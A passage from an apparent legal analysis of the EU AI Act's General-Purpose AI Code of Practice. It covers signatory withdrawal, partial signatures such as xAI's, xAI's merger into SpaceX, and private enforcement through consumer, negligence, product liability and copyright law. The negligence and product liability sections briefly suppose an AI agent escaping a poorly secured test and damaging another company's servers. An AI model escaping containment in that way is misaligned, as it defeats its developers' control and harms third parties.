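Withdrawing from the Code does not cancel an earlier infringement, because the infringement is a breach of the Act. If a company reports a death two months late in autumn 2026 and leaves the Code that December, the Commission can still fine it for infringing Article 55.

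The AI Office also keeps the documents the company has filed. The European Commission promises to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in them, but nothing in the Act requires it to return or disregard them. They could be awkward for the company if, for example, it described a safeguard in its last model report as necessary to keep the risk acceptable, then removed that safeguard after leaving the Code. The Commission would then have good reason to ask what had changed.

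Open inquiries continue after a signatory withdraws, because the Commission's powers apply to providers whether or not they have signed. A binding commitment under Article 93(3) also remains in force, because it depends on a Commission decision and not on the signature.

Credit towards a lower fine is less certain, but neither Article 101 nor the guidelines require the company to still be a signatory when the Commission sets the amount. Suppose an infringement lasted from September 2026 to March 2027 and the company left the Code in January. It could fairly ask for credit for related commitments it had kept until then. For the later months, it could only argue that its continued precautions made a smaller fine proportionate. The Commission told signatories that they were free to leave, so it should not raise the fine because the company did.

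### Example 4: a withdrawal after a request for information

A fictional developer has signed all three chapters and sells a model with systemic risk. On 2 November 2026 it receives a formal request to explain how it protects the model's parameters against theft and whether it encrypts them as the Code's security appendix recommends. It has until 30 November to reply. The company has not encrypted the parameters. On 9 November the chief executive sends the AI Office a letter withdrawing the company's signature.

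The deadline and the fines for a missing or false answer still apply. The request concerns the Article 55 duty to protect the model adequately, and the letter does not affect that duty.

The company would be wrong to refuse to answer the question about encryption on the ground that the Code no longer applies to it. Encryption is relevant to whether the protection was adequate under the Act, and the question also covers months when the company was a signatory.

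Leaving the Code has also made the developer's defence harder to present. If it had stayed, it could have argued that its isolated servers protected the parameters as well as encryption would, and that it had therefore kept its commitment under Measure 6.2. It can still make the argument about the servers, but now it also has to explain how it meets all its other obligations under Articles 53 and 55.

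The Commission might cite the timing of the withdrawal as a sign that the company knew its security was poor. This would be weak evidence, because the company may have been planning to leave for months. An internal email warning about the missing encryption would be much stronger evidence.

The letter does free the company from its promises for the future, such as sending the AI Office a report before it releases its next model. But the company would probably have done better to remain a signatory, encrypt the parameters before 30 November and describe the improvement in its reply.

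### Signing only some chapters

The Commission confirmed in July 2025 that companies could choose which chapters to sign (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers told they can opt out*, 2025). Two weeks later, xAI announced that it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). The company said it "supports AI safety" (The Standard, *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*), but it regarded the copyright provisions as overreach.

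The Commission's guidance lets a company leave out chapters but does not mention leaving out single commitments or measures. The labelling code expressly rules out signing individual commitments. A company that objects only to the complaints procedure in the Copyright chapter therefore has to sign the whole chapter or leave it out.

xAI's duties are a mixture of a signatory's and a non-signatory's:

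| Conduct | Does it break a commitment? | What the Commission would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| xAI skips an outside evaluation that the Code requires | Yes | That its testing was inadequate under Article 55 |
| xAI takes 20 days to send documentation to a downstream provider | No | That 20 days is too slow under Article 53 |
| xAI has no contact point for copyright complaints | No | That its copyright policy is inadequate under Article 53 |

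The last column would be the same if xAI had signed the whole Code or none of it. The partial signature affects the evidence and how xAI is supervised. In a copyright case, the Commission could not argue that xAI had accepted the Copyright chapter's measures, but xAI would have to explain its own policy without relying on the Code.

The European Commission also lets providers sign the Safety and Security chapter even if they have no systemic-risk model, and expects them to specify which of their models it will cover. If such a provider then skips a safety test the chapter requires, it breaks a commitment but cannot infringe Article 55, because that article does not apply to its model.

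### xAI's merger into SpaceX

xAI has changed hands since it signed. By early February 2026 it had become a subsidiary of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, according to Fortune (2026). On 6 May Musk wrote that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" and that its products would carry the name SpaceXAI, as Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026) records. Two weeks later SpaceX still referred to an xAI subsidiary in a US securities filing, and named the AI Act among the risks that subsidiary faced, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). dev.ua's *Elon Musk liquidated xAI and created SpaceXAI* reports that the separate legal entity has since ceased to exist.

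The effect on the signature depends on how SpaceX carried out the change. A new owner or brand name makes no difference if the company that signed still provides the models. If xAI merged into SpaceX, SpaceX would normally inherit xAI's undertakings, probably including the signature. If SpaceX took over the models and closed xAI down, the signature might not have passed to SpaceX, which had not signed the Code itself. The Commission's guidance does not cover any of these cases. The Commission still listed xAI as a signatory in September 2026, which may mean that it considered the signature valid or only that it had not updated the list.

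SpaceX could settle the matter by sending in a new form. Until it does, the AI Office could reasonably ask whether SpaceX accepts the safety commitments. Either way, the Act's obligations apply to whichever company provides the models. If that company is now SpaceX, the 3% limit on fines applies to SpaceX's own turnover, and the Commission does not have to argue over whether a parent company's turnover counts.

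### When the Code changes

The European Commission says the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review should come by summer 2027. Signatories can choose whether to sign a new version, so signing the 2025 version does not commit a company to later additions. If a new version cut the deadline for sending documentation from 14 days to seven, a company that had signed only the 2025 version could still reply on day 10 without breaking a commitment.

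It is less clear how long the old text would remain useful. The company could argue that it still follows a code the Commission assessed as adequate in August 2025. That argument would be reasonable if the update only tidied the wording, but much weaker if the Commission had changed the Code because models had become more dangerous or testing methods had improved, since Article 55 requires evaluations to reflect the state of the art. The Commission could then treat the company as a provider outside the current Code and ask it to explain the differences.

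The AI Office can also publish guidance on concepts in the existing Code without asking anyone to sign again. It could explain what counts as a qualified outside evaluator, for example. A signatory that disagreed could contest the interpretation or withdraw.

Even an up-to-date signature will lose most of its value once harmonised standards are ready. The European Commission calls a code "a temporary tool" for the period before then.

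### Has anyone withdrawn?

As of early December 2026, no signatory is publicly known to have withdrawn or threatened to. Some of the eight small firms that disappeared from the Commission's list may have left the Code or simply stopped trading. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI, by contrast, set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code, two days before the fining powers took effect.

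The nearest precedent is Twitter's withdrawal from the EU's voluntary code on disinformation in May 2023. Thierry Breton, then the responsible commissioner, told the company that its legal obligations remained. In December 2025 the Commission fined the company, by then called X, €120 million for breaches of the Digital Services Act, including misleading users with its paid blue checkmarks.

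## Can anyone besides the Commission act on a broken commitment?

Customers, competitors and rights holders can sometimes sue a signatory over conduct that breaks the Code, but they need a legal basis outside the Code. Consumer law comes closest to enforcing the commitments, but only if the company has told consumers that it follows the Code. Under most other laws, a broken commitment is at most evidence.

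| Who might act | Legal basis | State of the law |
|---|---|---|
| A business customer whose contract mentions the Code | Contract law | Settled |
| A consumer authority, consumer organisation or competitor | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | The rule is settled, but its application to the Code is untested |
| A consumer organisation | Representative action over an infringement of the AI Act | Untested for the obligations on model providers |
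| An injured person | Negligence or product liability | The right to sue is settled, but the use of the Code as evidence is untested |
| A rights holder | Copyright law | Settled, but a broken commitment is not enough |
| A rights holder or competitor | German private law, for a breach of Article 53 | Argued by commentators and disputed |

### Does a signature create a contract?

Signing the Code probably does not create a contract, although the point is untested. A contract requires both sides to intend legal consequences. The European Commission asks for a signature that can bind the provider, but a promise that one side can withdraw almost immediately looks more like a declaration of policy than a contract.

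Even if signing the Code did create a contract with the Commission, outsiders would have to show that the contract was meant to give them rights. Downstream providers and rights holders have the best case, since the Code promises downstream providers documentation and rights holders a complaints procedure. However, the procedure lets a rights holder, such as a photographer, complain to the company but includes no stated right to sue over a poor answer.

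A customer can avoid this problem by including the Code's commitments in its contract with the provider. If a bank's contract requires the provider to supply documentation within 14 days, as the Code does, the bank can sue for breach of contract on day 15, whatever Article 53 requires. The contract should specify which version of the Code applies and what happens if the provider withdraws from it.

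### What the Commission's exclusive power rules out

The Commission alone enforces Articles 53 and 55, so national authorities can only ask it to act. They may ask when this is "necessary and proportionate" for their own tasks, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*.

Article 88 gives the Commission no deadline for answering. In July 2026, the European Union introduced one for some AI systems, including most chatbots whose maker also developed the underlying model. If a national authority sends a reasoned request about such a system, the AI Office must say within four months whether it will act. The authority must name the provisions of the Act that it suspects the company of infringing, so a broken commitment alone would not be enough.

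It is less clear whether the Commission's exclusive power also prevents private claimants from suing in national courts. Article 88 seems to divide work between public authorities, and Article 85, on complaints, leaves other judicial remedies intact. But for model providers, the AI Act has no equivalent to the article on cooperation with national courts in the Digital Markets Act, which the Commission also enforces.

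The Commission's exclusive power does not stop anyone from enforcing other laws. Article 2(9) of the AI Act expressly preserves EU rules on consumer protection and product safety.

### Advertising the Code to consumers

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) prohibits companies from misleading consumers. Under Article 6(2)(b), breaking a commitment in a code of conduct can itself be misleading. Kutterer and Karathanasis describe the directive as the regulatory backstop that helped self-regulation gain acceptance in the EU.

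The Dutch consumer authority used this rule in 2010 against an energy supplier that claimed to follow its trade association's code. The supplier had broken the code by pushing offers on people who had only asked for information and by exploiting inexperienced or elderly customers.

A claimant would have to show that:

- the General-Purpose AI Code is a "code of conduct" and the company undertook to be bound by it;
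- the company broke a commitment that is firm and "capable of being verified";
- the company indicated in its marketing to consumers that the Code binds it;
- this was likely to make the average consumer take a decision about the product that they would not otherwise have taken.

The Code probably meets the directive's definition of a code of conduct, which covers rules that no Member State's law imposes and that define how traders behave in a business sector. Signing is voluntary, and developing AI models is a business sector. Because the directive has its own definition, it does not matter that the AI Act distinguishes codes of practice from codes of conduct, which it covers separately in Article 95.

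The Commission's involvement is not an obstacle either. The directive defines a "code owner" as "any entity" responsible for drawing up or revising a code, or for monitoring whether members follow it. The Commission's AI Office seems to fit this definition because it reviews the Code and monitors adherence.

A company has a better argument that it did not undertake to be bound, because the Commission has stated that signatories only "signal their intent to adhere". That argument would be unconvincing if the company's own advertising said it had committed itself to the Code.

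### Which commitments are firm and verifiable?

Some of the Code's commitments are much firmer than others. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Code gives providers considerable discretion over how they comply, and the more discretion a measure leaves, the harder it is to prove that a provider broke it.

| Promise in the Code | Is it firm? | Can a court verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| A contact point for copyright complaints | Yes | Yes, by looking for it |
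| Documentation for downstream providers within 14 days | Yes, unless there is a legitimate reason for delay | Yes, from the correspondence |
| Keeping model documentation for at least ten years | Yes | Yes, from the company's records |
| Outside evaluation of the most capable models | Yes, with two exceptions | Yes, from the company's records |
| Criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable | The company must have them but chooses their content | Only in part |
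| A healthy risk culture | Hardly | Hardly |

The ten-year period comes from the Future of Life Institute's summary. A consumer could not check it from outside, but the directive requires only that someone can verify the commitment. Article 12 also lets courts and authorities demand evidence for a company's factual claims and treat a claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. A signatory therefore could not defeat a case simply by keeping its test reports secret.

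### What counts as advertising the Code?

The company must refer to the Code in a commercial practice, meaning conduct directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers, so appearing on the Commission's list of signatories is not enough. A statement on a chatbot's subscription page would qualify, but one in an annual report would not, because recital 7 of the directive excludes material aimed mainly at investors, along with "corporate promotional literature". A blog post about AI policy is a less clear case, but it might qualify if it linked to a subscription offer.

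Many signatories sell mainly to businesses, which the directive does not protect. National law can protect business customers too, as Germany's Act Against Unfair Competition does against misleading claims about following a code.

The effect on consumers may be the hardest thing to prove. The directive's average consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", but few people choose a chatbot because its provider has a contact point for copyright holders such as photographers. They might care whether outside experts had checked it for dangerous abilities. A claimant only has to show a likely effect on consumers, not that anyone was actually misled. The Court of Justice held in *Trento Sviluppo* (2013) that a consumer's decision to enter a shop is covered, so a statement that persuades someone to open a subscription page might be enough.

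Suppose the developer in Example 2 sells its model to consumers as a chatbot and advertises it with the words "We follow the EU's AI Code, including independent safety testing", but nobody outside the company has tested the model. This is probably about as strong as a case under Article 6(2)(b) will get, because the advertisement mentions the Code, the commitment is firm, and the company's records will show that the commitment was broken.

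If a company falsely advertises that its model was independently tested, a consumer organisation might not need the Code to win a case against it. Article 6(1) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits false information about a product's main characteristics, including the results and "material features of tests or checks" carried out on it. This applies whether or not the company has signed the Code. Article 6(2)(b) is more useful where the advertisement says only that the company follows the Code, because the claimant then needs the Code to establish what the company promised.

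Annex I to the directive lists claims that are unfair in all circumstances, without proof of any effect on consumers. The first is falsely claiming to be a signatory to a code. A company that left the Code in January and still displayed "EU Code signatory" in March would fall under this rule. So might a company that signed one chapter and claimed to have signed the whole Code. Another entry prohibits false claims of official approval, so a signatory should not tell customers that the Commission has approved its model.

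### Who can sue, and for how much?

Each Member State must let people or organisations with a legitimate interest, including competitors, challenge unfair practices before a court or an administrative authority. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, could therefore in principle challenge a rival's claim to follow it. Courts or authorities can order a company to stop an unfair practice even without proof of loss, intention or negligence.

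In 2019 the European Union added digital services and digital content to the directive's definition of a product. It also gave harmed consumers remedies of their own, including compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or an end to the contract. National law sets the conditions for these remedies. For someone who paid €20 a month for a chatbot, the sum at stake would usually be too small to justify a lawsuit.

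National law also sets the fines, but when consumer authorities in several countries take coordinated action against a widespread infringement, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in the Member States concerned. If the company's turnover there is €500 million, the law must allow a fine of at least €20 million. If its turnover is unknown, the maximum must be at least €2 million. For a global company, 4% of turnover in those states will often be far less than the 3% of worldwide turnover that the AI Act allows.

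A consumer authority would have to decide whether the company broke the Code, a subject on which the AI Office has more expertise. In a similar situation, *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice allowed a competition authority to consider whether a company had broken data protection law, provided it cooperated with the data protection authorities. A consumer authority would likewise be wise to consult the AI Office.

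### Representative actions

Approved consumer organisations can sue on behalf of many consumers under the EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020. They can ask a court to stop an infringement or, where the law provides a remedy, to award compensation or refunds. The directive covers only infringements of the laws it lists, which include the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. A misleading claim about the Code could therefore lead to a representative action, which might make it worthwhile to seek refunds that are too small for subscribers to pursue individually.

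Article 110 of the AI Act added the Act to the list of laws covered by the Representative Actions Directive. It makes no exception for the obligations on model providers, which supports the view that the Commission's exclusive power does not prevent private claims. A consumer organisation might ask a court to stop an infringement of Article 55 that threatens consumers' collective interests. The provider would reply that only the Commission may enforce that article, and the Court of Justice would probably have to decide. Compensation would be harder to obtain, because the AI Act gives consumers no right to damages. A broken commitment would serve only as evidence in such a case.

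### Negligence

People harmed by an AI model can sue under ordinary national negligence law. The Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive to make some of these claims easier, but *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the EU abandoned the proposal in early 2025. Each country's courts therefore decide what reasonable care requires.

Courts often consult technical standards and industry practice to decide what reasonable care requires, and they could consult the Code in the same way. A signatory would find it hard to call a precaution unreasonable after promising to take it. But neither complying with a standard nor breaching it is conclusive. *Catastrophic Liability* cites an American case from 1932 in which a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of reasonable care, even though most tugboats had none. Likewise, a signatory could keep every commitment in the Code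 and still be negligent.

The claimant must also show that the failure caused the harm. If an AI agent escapes from a poorly secured test and damages another company's servers, the developer's broken commitments on containing risks are relevant. Its failure to report the escape within five days is relevant only if a prompt report would have limited the damage.

### The new Product Liability Directive

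The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of negligence, and it expressly treats software as a product. The company that sells an AI system can be liable as its manufacturer, and the provider of the underlying model can be liable as the maker of a defective component. The 1985 directive still covers products already on the market by that date, but it is disputed whether software counts as a product under that directive.

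Only natural persons can claim, and they can do so for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they do not use professionally. A company whose servers were damaged by an escaped AI agent would have to rely on other law.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A claimant could cite the Code as evidence of what people are entitled to expect from a responsible developer. This argument is plausible but untested. Most of the Code's safety measures concern large-scale dangers, so they may be of little help in explaining why a chatbot gave one person harmful medical advice.

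Under the directive, courts also presume a defect if the product breaches a "mandatory" safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The Code is voluntary, so breaching it does not trigger this presumption. To rely on it, the claimant would have to argue that Article 55 is such a requirement and prove that the provider infringed it.

The Code may matter more for the records it requires signatories to keep of how they follow its safety measures and where they fall short. Under the directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include these records. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product is defective.

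### Copyright claims

Rights holders remain free to take action against signatories, according to William Fry's *EU publishes final draft of general purpose AI code of practice*. Whether a signatory infringed copyright, by copying or otherwise using a protected work without permission or a legal exception, is a separate question from whether it broke the Code.

For example, a signatory whose crawler ignores robots.txt breaks Measure 1.3 of the Copyright chapter. If a photographer used robots.txt to opt out of text and data mining, the mining exception probably does not cover the copying, and she can sue for infringement. If the file was there for another reason, such as reducing website traffic, the signatory might still be able to rely on the exception. The image company in Example 3 breaks its commitment by failing to set up a complaints contact, which involves no copying.

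Recent German judgments were based on copyright law, not on the Code, and OpenAI's signature on the Code gave it no immunity. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, a Munich court found that ChatGPT had infringed copyright in song lyrics it had memorised, and that reproducing 15 words was enough in one case.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamburg ruled more favourably for developers, holding that the defendant was entitled to download a work because the opt-out was not in machine-readable form (Nägele, Henn and colleagues, 2026, *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*). It did not decide whether the later AI training was lawful. A court could use the Code to help decide what counts as machine-readable, and a signatory that had promised to obey robots.txt would find it hard to deny that the file is machine-readable. This use of the Code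 is also untested.

### Can rights holders enforce Article 53 themselves?

Some German commentators think rights holders can sue over a breach of the AI Act's copyright duties even where they cannot prove copyright infringement. Wolters Kluwer's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright* sets out the argument. German tort law lets people sue over the breach of a rule meant to protect them, and Article 53 requires providers to respect individual rights holders' opt-outs. The Court of Justice has also favoured private lawsuits that make EU law more effective, notably in *Muñoz* (2002).

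German unfair competition law offers a second route, which could be open to rival model developers and perhaps to rights holders, since they sell licences. The second part of Wolters Kluwer's analysis relies on *Lindenapotheke* (2024), in which the Court of Justice let competitors sue over breaches of the GDPR. The most useful remedy on either route would be an order to stop offering the model until it complies. Damages would cover only actual loss, whereas claimants in copyright cases can seek a notional licence fee instead. The main advantage over a copyright claim is that Article 53 applies even if the company trained its model outside the EU, where European copyright law may not reach.

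The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright and the meta regulation of intermediary services and artificial intelligence* (2024) takes the opposite view. It contrasts the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, which gives people a right to compensation, and reads recital 170 of the AI Act as suggesting that private parties can only complain to an authority. That reading is doubtful because the recital also says remedies under other laws remain available. But a 2024 study published by urheber.info rightly called the legal doctrine "still in flux".

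Even if the German commentators are right, their argument would allow people to enforce Article 53 but not the Code, which is not legislation. The lack of a complaints contact would not be enough for the photographers in Example 3 to sue the company. They would have to prove that its copyright policy falls short of Article 53, and if its model was on the EU market before August 2025, they would have to wait until August 2027.
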